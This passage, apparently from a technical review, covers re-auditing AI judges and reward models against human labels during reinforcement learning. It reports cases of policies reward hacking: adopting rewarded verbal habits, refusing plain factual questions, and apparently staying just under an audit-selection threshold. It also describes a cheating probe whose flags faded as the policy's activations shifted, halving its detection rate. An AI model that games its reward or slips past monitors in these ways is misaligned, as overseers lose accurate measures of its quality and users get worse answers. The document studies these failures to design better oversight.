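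Fine-tuning taught the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques. For stories, the smallest version used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more every 500 training steps. Much smaller amounts made the judge worse than before fine-tuning. The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A judge trained only on scores, with as many assessments as the largest version, led to over-optimization within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained only on critiques did as well as one trained on both, so human experts might not need to give scores.

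In these fine-tuning runs, the researchers successfully continued training from the latest policy. They also tried restarting from the original policy with the judge from each update. The judges all agreed with the expert about equally well on responses close to the original policy's, but only training against the later judges, which had learned from a trained policy's responses, recovered the full gain. So agreement on the original policy's outputs would not have identified the better judge to train against.

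Ye and Benton tried filling the judge's prompt with the responses it scored least consistently, and with those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better judge than choosing responses at random, though they ran each method only once or twice. A prompt can hold only five to ten assessed examples, which may leave less room for improvement than the thousands of choices in the DeepMind experiment.

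### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Some developers may prefer to leave the judge as it is and send difficult cases to another model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers. The reward model compares two responses and measures how unlike its training data the pair is. If that measure is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides instead.

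The researchers compared this with sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The first two rows show accuracy on public benchmarks, with 42% to 44% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1. The last row shows how often a policy trained with each method beat a baseline, with about 18% of pairs sent.

| Test | Reward model alone | Uncertain pairs sent on | Random pairs sent on | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
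|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| Arena-Hard, after training | 28.1% | 29.8% | 28.5% | Not tested |

Sending the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 clearly improved accuracy on the benchmarks but made little difference to the trained policy. The reward model also didn't learn from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it would have to send on similar pairs every time. Xu and colleagues suggest having people label the most uncertain pairs and adding those labels to the training data, which would make the method a way to renew the judge. The threshold for sending pairs to people would have to be much stricter, because the run in the table sent on about 21,000 pairs.

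This method can't correct mistakes on responses that resemble the training data. If a bad response resembles good ones from that data, the reward model will score it without requesting a human label, and the policy can keep exploiting the error.

### Retraining on known exploits

A developer who has found the tricks a policy uses might retrain the judge to reject them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a reward model for clinical counselling trained on about 30,000 examples of psychologists' preferences. The first policy trained against it learned habits such as starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay". Its reward kept rising while its score on a counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of training.

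The researchers listed 20 such habits and built about 15,000 new pairs, each with one reply that had none of the habits and one that had at least one. The retrained reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained against it, the policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell while its reward increased, and most of the habits it picked up were new.

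This suggests that one round of targeted repairs may not be enough, but it doesn't show that fresh human labels fail, because nobody labelled the new pairs by hand. The "good" reply in each pair had to score in the old reward model's top quarter, so any bad habit missing from the list could have appeared among the good examples.

Adding penalties during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's replies and could write a penalty for a habit the reward model seemed to reward. Another model then checked every reply against the current penalties. The benchmark score averaged 3.84 over the last quarter of training. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, which might have favoured the method. The gap was similar when Kimi-K3 graded the benchmark (4.05 against 3.59).

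### When a model stands in for the people

The main objection to most of this evidence is that the "human" was another model.

| Study | Who supplied the new labels | Who judged the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| Wolf and colleagues | A larger reward model | The same reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same reward model |
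| Ye and Benton | Claude Opus | Claude Opus |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Benchmarks graded by models |
| Baldo and colleagues | Automatic selection | A benchmark graded by models |

In three of these studies, the model that supplied the labels also judged the result. If that model mistakes flawed responses for good ones, the renewed judge will learn to reward the flaw, and the final score will count it as an improvement. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference judge made this mistake with invented refusals.

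Model labels are also more regular than human ones. The DeepMind simulator chose between two responses at random, with probabilities from the same formula that its reward models used to predict choices. People don't follow a formula that closely, and they often disagree with one another. Every method would probably need more labels if the labels were noisier, so the tenfold saving might still hold, but a simulator can't establish that.

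Simulated labels also make it easy to overlook the comparisons needed for evaluation. The offline method in the DeepMind comparison saved a checkpoint every 160 batches and kept the one with the best win rate on 1,000 test prompts. Training on 200,000 labels produces about 20 checkpoints, so people would have had to make up to 20,000 comparisons that aren't included in the label count.

The findings about how to run the loop are more likely than the exact savings to hold with human labellers. Labelling newer outputs helped in the crowdworker experiment as well as in the simulations. The reason to restart from the original policy is that an over-optimized policy varies its responses little, whoever labels them. To check whether a renewed judge has produced a better policy, a developer can show people responses from the old and new policies without saying which is which. About 384 comparisons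 would estimate the new policy's win rate to within 5 points.

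## How often to re-audit during training

The experiments on renewing judges collected fresh labels from once every 64 prompts to about once a week, and most of those labels came from models. People are slower and cost more, so a developer who relies on human labels has to ration them over a training run. The table compares five rules for deciding when to collect them.

| Rule | What triggers an audit | What it depends on | What it misses |
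|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | A set number of training steps | The judge losing reliability slowly compared with the interval | Exploits that spread between two audits |
| Event | A new domain, judge version or reward, or a jump in the training logs | The change showing up in something the developer records | Loss of reliability with no visible sign |
| Distance | The policy moving a set KL divergence from the last version audited | The judge, the prompts and the human standard staying the same | Rare flaws that grow while the divergence stays small |
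| Predicted exposure | A date calculated from how quickly known flaws earn rewards | A list of flaws, and a timing formula that fits the training recipe | Unlisted flaws and later exploits |
| Accumulating evidence | A running test on random human labels crossing a threshold | A steady supply of quick labels | Flaws too rare to move the overall error rate |

### Fixed intervals

Auditing after a fixed number of steps is the easiest rule to plan and staff. If audits come every 100 steps and a flaw appears at a random moment, it goes unseen for 50 steps on average and 100 at worst. Labelling adds to this delay. Liu and colleagues' runs took about five days for 1,200 steps, or ten steps an hour, so a day of labelling would add 240 steps. The developer can pause the run during labelling, or keep training and save a checkpoint to return to if the audit fails.

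Auditing at a fixed interval suits a judge that loses reliability at a steady pace, and the evidence suggests that many don't. In the nine runs where Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted the first exploit before training, the exploit took hold between steps 40 and 80. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the reference judge's scores jumped sometime after step 700. Auditing every 100 steps would have been too late to catch the start of the exploits in Lyu's runs, and would have used about seven audits in Liu's runs before the scores jumped.

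A policy can keep its quality gains even if an audit comes late. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps against small reward models, with a KL penalty. They measured true quality with two larger reward models. In one run, true quality peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the training score kept rising. The share of the training score's gain that true quality didn't match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. A developer auditing every 300 steps would have run 230 steps after the peak without improving true quality, but without losing earlier gains either.

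### Events

Developers should re-audit the judge before resuming training when they add legal prompts to a medical run, switch to a new judge version, or edit the rubric, because the old measurement describes a different judge or a different population. They should also re-audit a repaired judge, because when Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited, a different one emerged.

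Other events that could prompt a re-audit appear in the training logs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends tracking things the reward should not affect. Its dashboard covers results on held-out prompts, growing response length, sudden spikes in particular keywords, and the gap between the reward model's scores and human scores. Only the last requires human raters. The guide also recommends storing the version of the reward code with every logged response, so that developers can rescore old responses after the code changes.

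Wang and colleagues' results show how much a dashboard like this could miss. They used automatic rewrites to remove eight habits from the policies' responses, such as heavy formatting, repeated sentences and closing summaries, and scored the responses again. The habits accounted for 6% to 30% of the unearned score, and the habits and length together accounted for at most about half. Part of the rest came from a change in what the policies were willing to answer, which neither a keyword count nor a length chart would reliably detect. Policies trained against one of the reward models learned to explain how to look a fact up instead of stating it. The share of plain factual questions they left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% in one model family and from 21% to 98% in the other.

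Reliability can also fall when nothing appears to go wrong. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a run in which a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, penalised responses it flagged as cheating. The policy never cheated, so every flag was a false positive. By step 400 the flags had almost disappeared, which looked like success. But the policy's activations had shifted, and the probe caught only 48% of known cheating examples, down from 89%. An AI judge reads text instead of activations, so it can't fail in exactly this way. Still, an event-based rule would not have triggered a check of the probe, which would have missed about half of any later cheating.

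### Distance travelled by the policy

A developer who keeps a copy of the last audited policy can estimate the current policy's KL divergence from it without any labels, by sampling responses from the current policy and comparing the probabilities that the two versions give them.

The divergence limits how much the judge's agreement with people can have changed. Agreement is a weighted average:

agreement = sum over responses of (probability of the response) × (chance that judge and person agree on it)

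If the judge and the human standard haven't changed, the second factor is the same for each response as it was before. Only the probabilities move:

change in agreement = sum over responses of (new probability − old probability) × (chance that they agree)

Agreement rises most if every response that became likelier is one on which the judge and the person always agree, and every response that became rarer is one on which they never do. The change then equals the total probability that moved from one set of responses to the other, called the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that distance:

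change in agreement ≤ total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

The argument also holds for the average over prompts if the mix of prompts stays the same. Like Moya and colleagues' bound on accepted errors, it allows a change of up to 0.10 at 0.02 nats and a change of any size at 2 nats.

The bound covers the agreement rate and total exposure, which is the share of outputs that are bad but that the judge accepts. It doesn't cover specificity or Youden's J, because their denominators change as bad responses become rarer. In the example with three kinds of response, J fell sharply over the first 0.69 nats while agreement rose.

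A cautious developer could re-audit whenever the policy has moved 0.02 nats since the last audit, but this is practical only for light training. If the square roots of the divergences between audits roughly add up to the square root of the total, a policy that moves 1.2 nats, as far as best-of-8 sampling, needs about eight audits. Some of Wang and colleagues' policies moved 64 nats, which would take about 57. Splitting 2,400 labels across 57 audits would leave 42 for each, and at agreement near 85% the margin of error would be 11 points, larger than the ten-point change the audits were meant to catch.

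Distance is also a poor signal of rare flaws. In the example, the divergence from the starting policy rises only from 0.69 nats at t = 10 to 0.77 at t = 30, while the flawed pattern grows from 0.5% of outputs to 3.9%. Most of the divergence arose before t = 10, when training removed the poor responses. Measuring from the policy at t = 10 is more informative, because it gives a divergence of 0.044 nats by t = 30. A 0.02-nat threshold would be crossed at about t = 26, when roughly 2.6% of outputs have the flaw. But this toy policy changes in only one way after t = 10. A real policy also changes its wording and length, and those harmless changes would constantly trigger re-audits.

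The rule is therefore most useful for deciding when an audit can wait. A policy that has moved 0.005 nats can't have changed its agreement rate by more than five points.

### Predicted exposure

If a developer knows which flaws the judge accepts and how often the policy produces them, Lyu and colleagues' onset formula, step 281 / exposure^1.03, gives a date for the first audit. Exposure here is counted in rewarded responses per step. The early edge of their 90% window was a little over half the predicted step, so the first audit should come no later than:

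latest step for the first audit = 150 / exposure^1.03

An exposure of 1 puts the audit at step 150, and an exposure of 3.3 puts it at step 44. In the nine runs with correct predictions, the exploit took hold 7 to 47 steps after the audit step. Seven steps leaves very little time to get labels back, so a developer who can't pause the run should audit earlier.

Flaws that nobody has listed are harder to plan for, because an audit of the starting policy can only put an upper limit on their exposure. Suppose people label 200 responses and find no bad ones that the judge accepted. Such responses could still make up as much as 1.5% of outputs. At 256 responses per step, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, the exposure would be 3.8, and the formula puts the first audit at step 38. If people label 600 responses and still find none, the first audit moves to about step 115. Any known pattern missing from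 all of Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples of a starting policy had an exposure of at most 0.19, which would put the first audit beyond step 800.

These later dates are extrapolated from a formula fitted to 300-step runs of one small policy, and a different training recipe could shift them substantially. The formula still gives a good reason to audit early rather than at even intervals.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit, so a developer who uses this rule has to remeasure production rates on the current policy after each audit, and monitor the flaws the judge accepts most often.

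### False alarms and a running test

Repeated audits raise the chance of a false alarm, as repeated tests on anchor scores do. If a developer runs 12 audits and stops training whenever a test at the 5% level shows a fall in agreement, false alarms will stop 46% of healthy runs. Dividing the 5% among the 12 audits fixes this but makes each audit less sensitive. With 200 labels and agreement near 85%, the smallest fall that triggers an alarm grows from about five percentage points to about seven.

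Accumulating evidence continuously removes the need for fixed audits. People steadily label small numbers of randomly chosen outputs from the current policy, and each label updates an anytime-valid betting test like the one used earlier on anchor sets.

For example, a developer might tolerate a judge error rate of 15% and want to detect a rise to 30%. The stake starts at 1. Each label showing that the judge was wrong doubles the stake, and each label showing that it was right multiplies the stake by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. If the error rate is exactly 15%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 = 1. As before, the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If the error rate is 30%, the stake reaches 20 after about 42 labels.

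This simple version handles a late change badly. If the judge is wrong only 10% of the time over a long stretch, the stake shrinks, typically to below 0.0001 after 100 labels, and has to recover that loss once the judge gets worse. Splitting the starting stake into many small parts and starting to bet one with each new label fixes this. With 1,800 planned labels and a threshold still at 20, one part has to grow 36,000-fold, which takes about 146 labels at a 30% error rate. The developer detects a sudden change more slowly than in the ideal case, but the delay no longer depends on how long the judge had been doing well.

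Some anytime-valid methods do not suit re-auditing during training. The interval that Gao, Hu and colleagues proposed estimates an average over responses from one fixed distribution, but training changes the distribution at every step. The betting test is suitable because it tests only whether the judge's error rate stays at or below 15%, which can be true or false even as the policy changes.

A pooled test can still miss a drop in quality confined to one topic. In Yitao Li's simulations of product monitoring, one test covering all topics never detected a mild drop of this kind at any of three sampling rates. Separate tests for each topic did detect it. A developer training on medicine, law and essays would need a test for each. Those tests would require a higher threshold to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, and each would have fewer labels with which to reach it.

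Li also tried raising the sampling rate as evidence built up:

sampling rate = floor + (1 − floor) × (stake / alarm threshold)

Varying the labelling rate used fewer labels than a fixed rate but detected changes more slowly. On the faintest changes, it did no better than a fixed rate with the same label budget. The labels came from a strong AI judge, which can work at any speed, but human labellers would need notice before the rate changed.

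### What random audits catch that cheaper monitors miss

Few studies have tested how often to audit. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, October 2026) does so for product launches instead of training runs. It considers a company that scores each proposed change to an AI product offline, for instance with an AI judge. The company ships changes with high scores at once, drops those with low scores, and runs an A/B test on those in between, comparing the old and new versions on randomly assigned users.

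Once this system is running, high-scoring changes ship without an A/B test, so nobody measures how they affect users. Schultzberg proves that data from the tested changes alone can't reveal the failure rate among the shipped ones, because any rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with that data. Testing a random share of the high scorers as well makes it possible to estimate the failure rate.

In the simulation, 150 proposed changes arrived in each period. In the seventh period, the changes with the largest gains on the offline score began to help users less or even harm them. The company had set its rule so that at most 10% of shipped changes would fail to help users. Without audits, 31% failed to help, or about six per period.

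Two cheaper monitors could not replace random audits:

- Watching the distribution of offline scores would have shown nothing, because the scores looked the same before and after the break.
- Watching how well the scores predicted the A/B tests detected the break in 1.7% of runs. Those tests covered only middling scores, and almost all the harm came from high ones.

Auditing 40% of the high-scoring changes and applying an anytime-valid test detected the break in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 periods after it began, or roughly 27 audited changes. The test gave a false alarm before the break in 2.5% of runs. Harmful launches after the break fell from 59 per run to 23.

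The audit rate mostly determines how quickly the failure is detected. Any rate above zero makes it detectable eventually, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question because it depends on the cost of an audit and the consequences of a delay. The 40% figure can't apply directly to training. A run of 1,200 steps with 256 responses per step produces about 307,000 responses, and 2,400 human labels cover 0.8% of them. The lesson about which responses to audit does carry over, because training reinforces the responses with the highest scores. A developer who asks people to label only borderline verdicts would leave those responses unchecked, repeating the cheap monitor's mistake.

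### Audits that feed the reward

An audit can also change the reward directly, and Wang and colleagues tested different audit frequencies for this. For a random share of responses, they replaced the reward with the larger reward models' score, minus a penalty if the training score had been much too high. They kept the product of the share and the penalty constant, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. Two other AI judges then compared the final policies' answers with the starting policy's.

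| Responses audited | Size of fine | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Across the three audit rates tested, including 5%, each tenfold increase in the rate added 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, heavy fines barely helped, partly because a few fined responses dominated each training update.

They also tried auditing the responses that the training reward model scored far higher than a second reward model did. Per audit, this was no better than random selection. The rule was meant to select 5% of responses, but it selected 8.2% as the policy changed, so it required more audits than planned. There was also a slight sign, possibly due to chance, that the policy had learned to stay just under the selection threshold, which it couldn't do if audits were random.

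Moya and colleagues tested a different correction on a toy task in which a model had to replace a string of digits and the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they also checked every accepted answer in full and trained against the errors they found, 97.2% of answers were correct. Checking a random quarter of the accepted answers instead gave 95.2%.

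Both results favour spreading audits thinly and randomly, but at rates human auditors can't match. Even Wang and colleagues' 2% condition used about 6,100 audits in 600 steps, and it did barely better than no audits. A few thousand human labels will probably help more if they are used to measure or retrain the judge than if they are used individually in the reward.

### One budget, three schedules

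A developer with 2,400 human labels for a 1,200-step training run could run 12 audits of 200 labels, run four audits of 600, or audit continuously with three labels every two steps, which would use 1,800 labels and leave 600 in reserve. The table assumes that labels come back immediately.

| | 12 audits of 200 | 4 audits of 600 | Trickle of 1,800, reserve of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps before someone reads an example of a new flaw in 5% of outputs | 50 | 150 | 13 |
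| Longest wait for that example | 100 | 300 | 39 (in 95% of cases) |
| Average steps to detect a rise in the judge's error rate from 10% to 30% | 50 | 150 | About 100 |
| Chance that nobody reads an example of a flaw in 0.5% of outputs within 100 steps | 37% | 68% | 47% |
| The same chance within 300 steps | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of a false alarm in a healthy run, testing each audit at the 5% level | 46% | 19% | At most 5% |

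Four large audits are hard to justify during training. Each measures agreement to within three points, compared with five for a smaller audit, but a flaw can spread for 300 steps before the next audit. A large sample also loses its apparent advantage in finding rare flaws if the developer keeps the suspicious responses from every audit and compares them, because three audits of 200 responses contain as many examples of a persistent flaw as one audit of 600.

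The trickle is the fastest way to put a new kind of response in front of a person. It is slower than the 12 audits at establishing that the overall error rate has risen, because a test that is checked after every label needs more labels to reach a conclusion. The test would also never flag a new flaw in 5% of outputs if it raised the error rate only from 10% to 15%, which is within the tolerance. To catch such a flaw, somebody has to read the responses and notice that several bad ones have something in common. Seeing three examples of a flaw in 5% of outputs takes about 40 steps on average, slightly sooner than the next audit of 200.

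The reserved labels cover what random labels miss. When the judge's average score jumps, the developer can use 200 of them, mostly on the highest-scoring outputs. This would almost certainly find a flaw that appears in 0.5% of outputs and raises the judge's score. The developer should keep another 200 for the final policy, which people will use, and the last 200 for a change of judge or domain.

On Liu and colleagues' timetable, a flaw that reached 5% of outputs at step 710 would typically be found at about step 723 with the trickle, step 800 with 12 audits, and step 900 with four. At ten steps an hour, those delays are about one, nine and 19 hours. The trickle needs people to label about 15 responses an hour, day and night. If they work only office hours, or take a day to reply, it loses most of its advantage, and 12 audits with a checkpoint saved at each would be the better plan.

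### What laboratories disclose

No major laboratory appears to have published how often it checks its training judges against human judgement. System cards, which companies release with new models, mainly describe tests of the finished model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises pre-release evaluations of dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards and the model's behaviour as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduces that model by describing its safety mitigations, especially for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) discusses parts of OpenAI's November card, including those on biological, cyber and self-improvement threats, safeguards and resistance to jailbreaks.

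Accounts of training describe the signals used but not how developers checked them. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught its model MAI-Thinking-1 to follow human preference and safety signals. OpenAI has described Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, which trains a model to write rubrics for an AI judge by rewarding rubrics that make the judge agree with a reward model's labels. A developer can compare the judge with the reward model as often as it likes without paying for new labels, but the comparison can't reveal errors that the two share.

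The most specific public figure is still from 2022, when Bai and colleagues described roughly weekly updates at Anthropic. Weekly labelling may have suited that project, but Liu and colleagues' whole run would have finished between two updates. Laboratories may well audit more often than they report. Without published schedules or results, outsiders can't tell whether a judge's reported agreement with people came from the start of training or the end.
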